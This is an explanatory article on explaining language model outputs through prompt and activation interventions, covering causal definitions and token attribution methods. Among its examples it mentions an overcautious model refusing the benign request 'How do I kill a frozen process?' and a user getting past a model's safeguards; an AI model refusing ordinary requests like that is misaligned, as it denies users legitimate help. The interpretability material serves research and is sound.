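# Explaining language model outputs by intervening on the prompt or on internal activations

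## What a language model computes and what an intervention on it is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. Intervention-based explanation is a family of methods for finding out why a model produced a particular output. A researcher changes one thing, lets the model recompute everything that depends on it, and observes how the output changes. The researcher can delete, mask or rewrite part of the prompt (an input intervention), or leave the text as it is and change the numbers that the model computes between prompt and output (an internal intervention). Understanding the effect of either kind requires a rough knowledge of what the model computes, which is the same in outline for nearly all current models.

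### From a prompt to the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example prompt "So long and thanks for". The program first splits the prompt into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. In the original transformer, the 2017 network design that today's models build on, each vector had 512 entries. The model must also take into account the order of the tokens. Older models add a position vector to each token's vector, while newer ones add position information at a later step, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

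The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more of them. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

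Here $x^{l}$ is the residual stream at the input to layer $l$. An activation is any vector the model computes at a given layer and position.

Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, and does the same at every position $j$ to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It compares the query with the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

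$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", attention puts large weights on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either. The sum runs only over $j \le i$, so nothing flows from a token to the positions on its left.

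The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, 2,048 per layer in the original design. A common choice of nonlinear function sets every negative number to zero, so a neuron can respond to two features together and to neither alone. The attention weights and layer norm are also nonlinear. Layer norm rescales the stream before each component uses it. So although the residual stream is a sum of contributions, the size and direction of each contribution depend on what is already in the stream.

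At the last position, "for", the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix. The result is one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

In the textbook's illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, so the log of the ratio is the difference between the two logits: $\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{the}} = \ln(0.44/0.33) \approx 0.29$. Intervention experiments often measure this logit difference because it doesn't depend on the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary. If an edit raised the logit of "your" by 2.3 and changed no other logit, the probability of "all" would fall from 0.44 to 0.19, but the logit difference between "all" and "the"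 would stay the same.

Finally, a sampler draws one token at random according to the probabilities. If it draws "all", the program appends "all" to the prompt and runs the model again. The model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. An early change can therefore affect everything the model writes afterwards.

### The computation as a causal graph

A language model's computation can be drawn as a causal graph, with a node for every token, activation and logit, and an arrow from each quantity to the ones the model computes from it. Anyone who has the model's weights has the exact equation behind every arrow, which is why an introduction to causal methods from the Stanford AI Lab calls deep learning models "closed, deterministic systems". An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to guess at the arrows and estimate their strength from data.

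Sampling is random, but we can separate the randomness from the rest of the computation. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses an old trick that adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and outputs the token with the highest total. This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the weights determine the whole generated text.

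An intervention overrides the value of a node in this graph. Judea Pearl writes it as $do(X = x)$. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it as setting $X$ to $x$ from outside, erasing all arrows into $X$, and computing the rest as usual. In a transformer, this means running the model up to the chosen node, overwriting the value there, and continuing the run.

Changing "So long and thanks for" to "So long and sorry for" replaces the token at position 4. The model looks up a vector for each token and computes only with that vector, so replacing the token is the same operation as replacing $x_4^{0}$, the residual stream at position 4 before any layer has acted. Deleting a word is messier because every later token moves one place to the left. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses notation that reflects this equivalence, treating the input as the activation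 at layer 0 and using the same $do$ for prompts, activations and weights. Changing the weights, however, gives a different model rather than a different run of the same one.

Input and internal interventions thus lie on one scale of depth, and the depth affects the result. Suppose a researcher lets the model process "thanks" and, after layer 6, overwrites the stream at that position with the vector from the "sorry" run. Copying an activation between runs like this is called activation patching. From layer 7 on, the heads at "for" read the "sorry" vector, but in layers 1 to 6 they have already read from "thanks", so the prediction depends on a mixture of the two. Editing the text does not produce this mixture. The mixture can help a researcher find the layer at which the information travels, but the model may never reach such a state on its own.

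Swapping a token changes the embedding at its position, but almost no embedding edits can be made this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, position 4 can start from only 50,000 different embeddings, which are isolated points in a continuous space. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations, where "almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on this result to study steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. It proves that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. A vector can be chosen so that the activations match those of a real prompt at one position, but they no longer match at the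 next token.

The theorem covers only exact equality, so some prompt might still produce nearly the same activations as steering. Mishra and colleagues searched for such prompts in three open-weight models by trying to convert steered activations back into tokens and by filling the prompt with examples of the desired behaviour. Even the closest candidates were far from the steered states. An internal intervention can therefore show what the model does in conditions that no user could create by typing.

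### Observing, setting, and asking what would have happened

Recording activations is observation, not intervention, no matter how many prompts are used. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, $P(y \mid x)$, is the probability of $y$ given that we see $x$. Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, is the probability of $y$ if someone sets $x$. The counterfactual, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, is the probability that $y$ would have occurred under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred. Answers at one level do not settle questions at a higher level. For example, a shop's sales records may include weeks when the price doubled, but the price doubled then for reasons that also affected customers, so the manager cannot tell from the records what would happen if she doubled it tomorrow.

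Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a model that refuses some requests. At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, then checks whether the activations at some layer predict refusal. If they do, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. An earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, for example, and pass that information both to the layer under study and, by a separate route, to the output. The activations at the layer under study would then predict refusal very well even though that layer contributed nothing to it.

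To intervene, the researcher overwrites that layer's activations and compares the refusal rate with the rate in unmodified runs. The violent vocabulary can no longer confound the result, because the overwritten activations don't depend on the earlier layer. If the rate changes, the layer affects refusal, at least for these prompts and this replacement value.

A counterfactual question is about one event. For example, if a user got past the model's safeguards with a particular prompt, one could ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that time. When the output is sampled, the answer depends on the random numbers drawn, so they have to be held fixed. In the "So long and thanks for" example, if the random numbers are 0.2 for "all" and 0.9 for "the", and log-probabilities are used as logits, the total is −0.62 for "all" and −0.21 for "the". If the other tokens' totals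 are much lower, the sampler outputs "the". An intervention that raises the logit of "all" by 0.5 raises its total to −0.12, so the output would have been "all" with the same random numbers. If new random numbers were drawn, a change of token might be due to chance alone.

The random numbers used to generate an existing text are usually lost. Ravfogel and colleagues draw new ones from the values compatible with that text, then rerun an altered model with them. In one experiment, they edited the weights of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% named Rome and the rest still named Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Because the random numbers were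 the same, the edit accounts for the differences, though partly indirectly, since each changed word alters the context for the words after it. The results also depend on the choice of sampler, because two samplers can have identical probabilities and still produce different counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel sampler mainly on the grounds of its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice.

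Joshi and colleagues doubt that most experiments in the field reach the counterfactual level. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if the activation at layer 5 had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". The obvious test is to copy that activation into the run and observe the output. They consider the result only interventional evidence, because a counterfactual also requires inferring the background factors behind the actual run and holding them constant. This objection looks weak for a single run of the raw network, because the background consists of the prompt, the weights and the sampler's noise, and the experimenter can fix all of them. It is much stronger when the conclusion is about a concept, such as the model's record of where a monument stands, because the weights supply equations only for vectors.

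### Why exact experiments leave room for dispute

A researcher can run any single intervention exactly and repeat it with the same result, but explanations built from interventions are still disputed. The Stanford AI Lab introduction points out that a complete account of the arithmetic does not answer the questions people have, such as whether a model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Answers to those questions are general statements that use ordinary concepts. A statement such as "The model refused because of this phrase" covers many possible interventions, and any experiment carries out only some of them.

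Researchers have to choose which interventions to run, because there are far too many to try them all. To find out whether the word "thanks" in a prompt affected the output, one can delete it, blank it out, or replace it with "sorry" or "gratitude". These changes test different things and may well give different results. Inside the model, one can set an activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ prompts of five tokens, and a small model with 12 layers of 8 attention heads has $2^{96}$, or roughly $8 \times 10^{28}$, sets of heads that one could switch off together.

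The other difficulty is that a result may not hold beyond the prompts and values in the experiment. An effect that holds on average over a set of prompts may be absent for the prompt being explained, and an effect on one prompt may not recur on its paraphrases. An effect also does not establish what role a component plays. Joshi and colleagues argue that a changed answer after changing a group of heads does not show that the behaviour needs those heads, since another route through the network might produce the same behaviour.

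Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often the wording of published research goes beyond its evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, they assigned each method and each claim to one of Pearl's levels. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, as when researchers measure the effect of a patch and write that a component "encodes" something. The figure is rough because the papers were not a random sample, a language model did the first round of labelling under human oversight, and the scoring depended on verbs that many researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

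## What it means for a phrase in the prompt to cause an output

"The model refused because of this phrase" is a claim about a single event. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) contrasts such claims, like "David's 30 years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year", with general ones, like "smoking causes lung cancer". Philosophers call causation in single events token causation, a term unrelated to the tokens of a language model. The claim about the phrase has at least four possible meanings, and even on ordinary prompts it can be true under one and false under another.

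### Four definitions

A phrase in the prompt is a but-for cause of a refusal if the model would not have refused without it. Courts use this test. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther use the name "simple counterfactual account" for the theory that a cause is nothing more than a but-for cause.

A phrase is sufficient if the model refuses whenever the phrase is present, whatever else the prompt contains. Almost no phrase meets this definition, since a user can put it in a translation exercise, which the model may complete without refusing. Researchers therefore vary only part of the prompt. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models match clients with financial advisors. They kept one fact about the client, blanked out the other 17, left the list of advisors in place, and checked whether the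 recommendation stayed the same.

A phrase raises the probability of a refusal if

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid do(\text{phrase present})) > P(\text{refusal} \mid do(\text{phrase absent}))$$

This suits a model that samples its output, but a factor can raise the probability of an outcome in general and still play no part in a given case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women outright. Bad credit makes rejection more likely. Alice has bad credit and is rejected, but the bank never checked her credit. The but-for test doesn't help, because she would still have been rejected if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit.

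Halpern and Pearl's notion of an actual cause deals with this case by freezing part of what happened. In Halpern's 2015 version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $Y$ if both occurred, if there is a set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w^*$ such that

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^*]\, \neg Y$$

for some alternative value $x'$, and if no smaller part of $X$ would do. The formula says that in the causal model $M$ with background conditions $u$, changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at its actual values prevents $Y$. Alice did not in fact fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Nothing we could hold fixed makes a change in her credit matter. When $W$ is empty the definition reduces to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

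Actual causes also help fix a flaw in the definition of sufficiency. If a model refuses every prompt, even the word "please" counts as sufficient for a refusal. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) rules out such cases by requiring that some part of a sufficient cause also be part of an actual cause.

### Three small prompts

Suppose a model gets the prompt "Explain how to hot-wire a car and how to forge a cheque", and that it refuses if the prompt contains either request. The refusal is overdetermined. Each request is sufficient for it, but neither is a but-for cause, because the model still refuses when only one is deleted. Under Halpern's definition, the two requests together are the cause and each is only part of it. The earlier versions by Halpern and Pearl allowed other variables to take values that they did not actually have. Each request was then a cause by itself, because the refusal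 depends on it once the other is removed. Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded measure in 2004, which Urbaniak and colleagues restate. A candidate's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. Here each request has a responsibility of 1/2. If the prompt contained ten such requests, each would have a responsibility of 1/10.

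Now suppose the same prompt goes to a model with different wiring. One component detects the car request, triggers the refusal, and switches off a second component that would have detected the cheque request. This is pre-emption, as in a standard example that Halpern discusses, where Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have. Deleting the car request lets the second component switch on, so the model still refuses. But if a researcher deletes the car request and keeps the second component off, as it was in the original run, the model answers. The car request is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, but the cheque request is not, because deleting it doesn't prevent the refusal, whichever components the researcher holds at their actual values.

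Both models refuse exactly when the prompt contains at least one of the requests, so no experiment on the prompt alone can tell overdetermination from pre-emption. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows more generally that, in causal models where independent inputs feed directly into a yes-or-no output, the actual causes are the same as the contrastive explanations, which are the smallest sets of inputs whose change can change the output. Freezing variables makes a difference only if the causal model includes variables between input and output.

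The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. In Halpern's example of a forest fire, a dropped match and a lightning strike would each have been enough to start the fire, and each is only part of a cause. If we add variables for "match only", "lightning only" and "both", the match and the lightning each become a cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because adding the variables indicates that we care how the fire started. But researchers can describe a language model by its layers, heads or neurons, and the same refusal may have different actual causes under each description.

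Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I unlock a phone without its owner noticing?" but answers if the user either replaces "unlock" with "charge" or leaves out "without its owner noticing". Each phrase is then a but-for cause of the refusal, and neither is sufficient without the other.

| | Either request triggers refusal | Car request pre-empts cheque request | Refusal requires both phrases |
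|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | neither | neither | each |
| Sufficient | each | each | only the two together |
| Raises probability, rest of prompt fixed | neither | neither | each |
| Raises probability, other phrase present half the time | each, by 0.5 | each, by 0.5 | each, by 0.5 |
| Actual cause | the two together | car request | each |

The 0.5 in the last column arises differently from the others. When either phrase is enough to trigger a refusal, the model refuses every prompt that contains a given phrase and half of those that don't. When a refusal requires both phrases, the model refuses half of the prompts that contain a given phrase and none of the others. The average effect is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot show whether one phrase is enough or both are required.

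In real models, too, the most necessary facts are not always the most sufficient. Pawar and colleagues asked eight models for the three facts that had most influenced their choice of advisor, then ranked those facts in two ways, by how often changing a fact changed the choice and by how often keeping only that fact preserved it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

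### Causes that one-at-a-time tests miss

The simplest experiment on a prompt is to delete each phrase in turn, but in the hot-wiring example this would find no cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes this criticism of experiments on internal components, and it also applies to phrases. One could reply that a model's outputs are matters of degree, so a redundant cause should still have a small effect, but Mueller points out that researchers usually keep only effects above some threshold. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.95 when the prompt contains one of the requests and 0.98 when it contains both. Deleting either request lowers the probability by only 0.03, so a threshold of 0.05 would exclude both.

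Testing every combination of phrases would solve the problem, but a prompt with 20 phrases has over a million combinations. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set step by step, and also activating a component where it is normally inactive. For prompts, the second method means inserting the phrase into a harmless text. Inserting the car request would raise the refusal rate from about zero to 0.95, revealing the cause that deletion missed.

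It is unclear how often overdetermination matters inside a model. In 2024, Mueller knew of cases of pre-emption, in which backup components take over when a researcher disables the main ones, but of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant components mostly add to each other's effects, which lets researchers detect each one. Overdetermination is easy to produce in prompts, and writing "answer in French" at both the top and the bottom of one probably does so.

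Mueller also warns that if A causes B and B causes C, A does not necessarily cause C. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards her, and she survives because she ducks, but she does not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, a drug's name in a prompt might activate an internal caution signal that keeps the answer harmless, even though the answer would also have been harmless without the name. Showing that a phrase affects a component and that the component affects the output therefore does not establish that the phrase affects the output.

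### What replaces the phrase

Halpern's definition requires only that *some* alternative value would have prevented the outcome. This works well for a variable with two values, but a phrase has countless alternatives. Replacing "please" with a request for bomb-making instructions would turn most polite answers into refusals, so "please" would count as a cause of those answers. To avoid this, a causal claim about a phrase has to name the replacement, as in "the model refused because the prompt contained this phrase rather than that one."

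Suppose an overcautious model refuses to answer "How do I kill a frozen process?" Deleting "kill" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so any change in the output may be due to the broken grammar. A mask, as in "How do I ____ a frozen process?", marks the position of a missing word, which the model can try to infer. Replacing "kill" with "terminate" changes the word but keeps the request, while replacing it with "start" changes the request too. Because these edits change different things, the model might well answer after some and refuse after others without contradiction.

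*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) argues that the right replacement depends on what the explanation is for, and mainly uses underscores as a mask. The researcher must also choose whether to replace a word, a sentence or an entire document. These choices affect the measurements. When Pawar and colleagues tested two Claude models on prompts that included the fact that the model had ranked first, replacing that fact with its opposite changed the output in 61.5% of trials, and blanking it out did so in 53.1%.

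The "terminate" edit also separates the effect of a token from the effect of its meaning. If the model answers the question with "terminate", the word "kill" caused the refusal, not what the user wanted. If it still refuses, the meaning is the better explanation, though one synonym is weak evidence. Unlike a token, a meaning can be phrased in many ways, so its effect is at best an average over a chosen set of phrasings. In another task, Pawar and colleagues had models rate the risk of prompts from 1 to 5, and replaced a risky passage with another from the same category, such as profanity. This still changed the rating in about 31% of trials. Wording accounts for only part of that, because passages in the same category can differ in severity and even a one-point change counted.

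Conversely, the token can stay the same while its meaning changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a text game in which the model picks numbered options. Option 2 is to hide when the model meets a bear but to face the animal when it meets a lion, so a model that outputs "2" both times has chosen opposite actions.

### Which outcome to compare

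"The output" is just as ambiguous as "without the phrase". One candidate is the probability of a fixed response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ to the prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this exactly, without sampling, but it covers only one wording. Suppose deleting a phrase cuts the probability of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" from 0.30 to 0.05, while other refusals become more likely by the same amount. The phrase then affected the wording of the refusal but not the overall probability of refusing.

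The second candidate is the rate of a behaviour over many samples. Goethals and colleagues measure this rate with a separate classifier that judges whether each output is, for example, toxic. The rate ignores differences in wording, but it depends on the classifier and has sampling error. With 100 samples for each of two prompts and a refusal rate near 50%, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so detecting small effects requires far more samples.

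Neither candidate definition is enough to determine whether the phrase caused the particular output a user sees. If a model refuses 60% of the time with a phrase and 40% without it, whether a given refusal would have happened without the phrase depends on the random draws that produced it.

### Replaying the same random draws

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that can answer this. It uses the same Gumbel noise as the Louvre experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, but it records the draws instead of inferring them afterwards. While the model writes the original answer, the program saves the state of the random number generator at every position. After an edit, it restores the saved states, recreates the same random numbers $u_{j,t}$, and combines them with the new probabilities $p'_j$ to choose each token:

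$$t_j = \arg\max_t \left( \log p'_j(t) + u_{j,t} \right)$$

The researcher can edit the prompt or a word that the model has already written. In the second case, reusing the original seed is not enough to give each later word the same random draw as before. If the researcher pastes in the first half of an answer and lets the model continue, the random number generator's first draws, which were originally used for the first half, are used for the second half instead.

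Chatzi and colleagues tested a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, in which a Captain Lyra finds a legendary island and loses everyone she loves. They changed the name in the first sentence to Maeve and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh random draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence stayed the same, but Maeve was later reunited with a lost love. Because the draws were identical, the name change caused the different ending. The same method also revealed an effect that did not appear in the group medians. In fictional census records written by the model, men and women had the same median income. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex in each record and replayed the draws, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

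These results hold only for the Gumbel sampler. Suppose an answer begins with "Sure", "Sorry" or "First" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that without a certain phrase the probabilities would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A common sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws one point. If the point is 0.65, the original answer begins with "Sorry", which covers 0.4 to 0.7. Without the phrase, "Sorry" covers 0.1 to 0.6, so the answer would have begun with "First". With the Gumbel sampler, an answer that began with "Sorry" would still have done so without the phrase, because removing the phrase multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by a larger factor than that of any other token, so its total stays the highest. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability and consider it desirable, but note that others have questioned whether it suits every application.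 Restricting the choice to the most likely tokens, as many deployed systems do, removes the guarantee.

Pona and colleagues object that replaying the draws always favours the token that the model originally produced, even when its meaning has changed. In the text game, a model that chose option 2 to hide from the bear becomes more likely to choose option 2 with the lion, where that option means facing it. They propose carrying over the kind of action, such as cautious or bold, instead of the token. This gives more sensible predictions of an agent's behaviour, but someone has to choose the categories.

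If the model acts on the outside world, the world's randomness matters too. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied a model that configures a mobile network from written instructions. They had a record of the model's random draws but had to infer the network's with a simulator. They then estimated what a different instruction would have led to. Across 100 test cases, their average error for data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the real system with the new instruction. The "real" network in these experiments was a more detailed simulation, so they could know the true answer.

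### Are causes in the prompt well defined?

Mueller describes a neural network as a complete causal graph. If it is one, it seems to follow that there is always a fact about which phrases caused an output, even if that fact takes a lot of work to find. This argument depends on five premises.

1. The prompt, the weights and the random draws together determine the output. This is true of the model itself. It fails for an agent whose results also depend on an environment that nobody can replay.
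2. Every edited prompt therefore has a definite output. Its probabilities are definite, but which sample the model would have produced depends on the sampler, as in the case of "Sorry" and "First".
3. "Without the phrase" describes one edited prompt. The frozen process is a counterexample, since deletion, a mask, "terminate" and "start" give four. If the supposed cause is a meaning, there are as many edited prompts as there are ways to express the alternative.
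4. "The output" describes one outcome. It does not if the phrase changes the wording of a refusal and leaves the refusal rate as it was.
5. A phrase is a cause exactly when the outcome differs between the two prompts. Overdetermination and pre-emption are both counterexamples. Pre-emption is the more serious of the two, because no definition based only on prompts and outputs can identify the request that did the work.

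A researcher can fix the middle three premises by specifying the sampler, the replacement and the outcome. The question then has a definite answer, but a narrower one than "the model refused because of this phrase" suggests. To fix the last premise, the researcher needs a different definition of cause and, in cases of pre-emption, must also examine the model's internals.

The prompt about unlocking a phone is compatible with all five premises. Each phrase is a cause of the refusal under both the but-for test and Halpern's definition. But neither determines how much each phrase contributed, because removing either phrase removes the whole effect.

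## Giving each input token a score

Attribution methods give each token in a prompt an attribution score, a number meant to be its share of the responsibility for the output, which the but-for test cannot measure. The methods differ in which altered inputs they run through the model and how they combine the results, and they can disagree even about whether a token raised or lowered the output.

A two-word film review is enough to produce such a disagreement. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "not bad", and a researcher can replace either word with a mask. The model gives these scores:

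| Input | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| both words masked | 0 |
| "not" alone | −0.5 |
| "bad" alone | −3 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

A method measures effects against a baseline, which here is the input with both words masked. The full review scores 1 point higher than the baseline, so there is 1 point to divide between the two words.

### Leave-one-out

The most direct method removes one token at a time from the full text and records how far the output falls. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, the score of token $i$ is

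$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

"Not" gets 1 − (−3) = 4 and "bad" gets 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. "Bad" has a positive score, despite being a negative word, because the review would score lower without it. The two scores add up to 5.5, far more than the 1 point there is to share, because leave-one-out measures each word's effect with the other word in place.

When the output is a text, the usual quantity is the log-probability of the response that the model actually gave. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes the score of a context segment $c_i$ as

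$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus c_i, X)$$

where $C$ is the context, $X$ the question and $Y$ the response. A score of 2.3 means that the response becomes about ten times less likely without the segment. If two segments contain the same fact, the response is overdetermined and both score close to zero, which can mislead anyone who reads a low score as a sign that the model already knew the fact from training.

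Leave-one-out takes one run for the full text and one for each token, so a prompt of 5,000 tokens needs 5,001 runs. Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens reduces the number of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists other ways to reduce computation, such as reusing stored computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, scoring the text hierarchically, and using a proxy model in place of the original. The paper itself works out how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, provided the model's behaviour is stable in a certain sense.

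### Gradients

A gradient is a slope. It tells us how fast the output would change if we nudged a token's embedding by a tiny amount. One forward run and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all tokens together. Gradient times input multiplies each token's embedding $x_i$ by its gradient:

$$\text{GI}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This estimates how the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope at the actual input stays constant throughout. The method therefore approximates leave-one-out with the zero vector as the baseline, but it takes less compute because it never runs the model on an altered input.

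To apply it to "not bad", we need scores for words that are only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (masked) to 1 (present) for "not" and "bad". The simplest function that passes through the four scores in the table is

$$f(a,b) = -0.5a - 3b + 4.5ab$$

where the last term is the interaction between the words. At the full review, the slope is −0.5 + 4.5 = 4 for "not" and −3 + 4.5 = 1.5 for "bad". These are the leave-one-out scores, because $f$ is a straight line in each variable when the other is fixed.

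In real networks, the output curves as the inputs change. If we replace $a$ with $3a^2 - 2a^3$ and $b$ with $3b^2 - 2b^3$, the four scores in the table don't change, but the function levels off near each of them. Both slopes at the full review are therefore zero, and so are both attribution scores. This problem is called saturation.

Integrated gradients gets around it by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

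$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

In the example, both words fade in together, so $a = b = t$. "Not" gets $\int_0^1 (-0.5 + 4.5t)\,dt = 1.75$ and "bad" gets $\int_0^1 (-3 + 4.5t)\,dt = -0.75$. The two scores add up to 1, the whole change from the baseline, and "bad" now has a negative score. The curved version of the function gives the same scores.

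A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use 20 steps and take the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, as the baseline. With steps at $t$ = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, the scores for "not bad" would be about 1.86 and −0.64. They add up to 1.22 instead of 1, and comparing these two totals is a useful check on whether there are enough steps. The method is slow for long answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, say that explaining one answer of 5,000 tokens can take more than 10 hours.

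The intermediate points are also unusual inputs, because an embedding 30% of the way from the end-of-sequence token to "bad" doesn't correspond to any token.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared such methods on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed the embeddings of either the highest-scoring tokens or all the other tokens, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer between the two cases. On reading-comprehension questions, the difference was 62 percentage points for integrated gradients, 29 for gradient times input and 2 for random scores. On film reviews, the differences were 11, 1.7 and 1.5 points. Gradient times input approximates the effect of zeroing an embedding, so its poor results suggest that the slope at the full input does not reliably predict the effect of removing tokens in a model of this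 size.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the mathematics of dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. Start from the baseline, add the tokens one by one in a random order, and record how much the output changes as each token arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

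The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. Adding "not" first changes the score by −0.5, and adding "bad" then raises it from −0.5 to 1, a change of +1.5. Adding "bad" first changes the score by −3, and adding "not" then raises it by 4. The average change is (−0.5 + 4)/2 = 1.75 for "not" and (1.5 − 3)/2 = −0.75 for "bad".

Leave-one-out gives "bad" +1.5 and Shapley gives it −0.75, and both calculations are correct. "Bad" raises the score when "not" is present and lowers it when "not" is absent. Leave-one-out measures only the first case, which is the one in this review, while Shapley averages the two. Someone who wants to know how deleting "bad" would change this review's score needs the +1.5. The −0.75 better describes what the word tends to do, though no single edit of the text changes the score by that amount.

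In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used Shapley values to unify several attribution methods under the name SHAP. According to *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), they showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy a certain list of desirable properties. But the proof takes $v$ as given, and $v$ depends on how one removes a word. If deleting "not" instead of masking it left "bad" with a score of −2, the Shapley values would be 1.25 and −0.25.

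Exact values need a run for every subset of tokens, so in practice SHAP estimates them from a sample.

### Local linear surrogates

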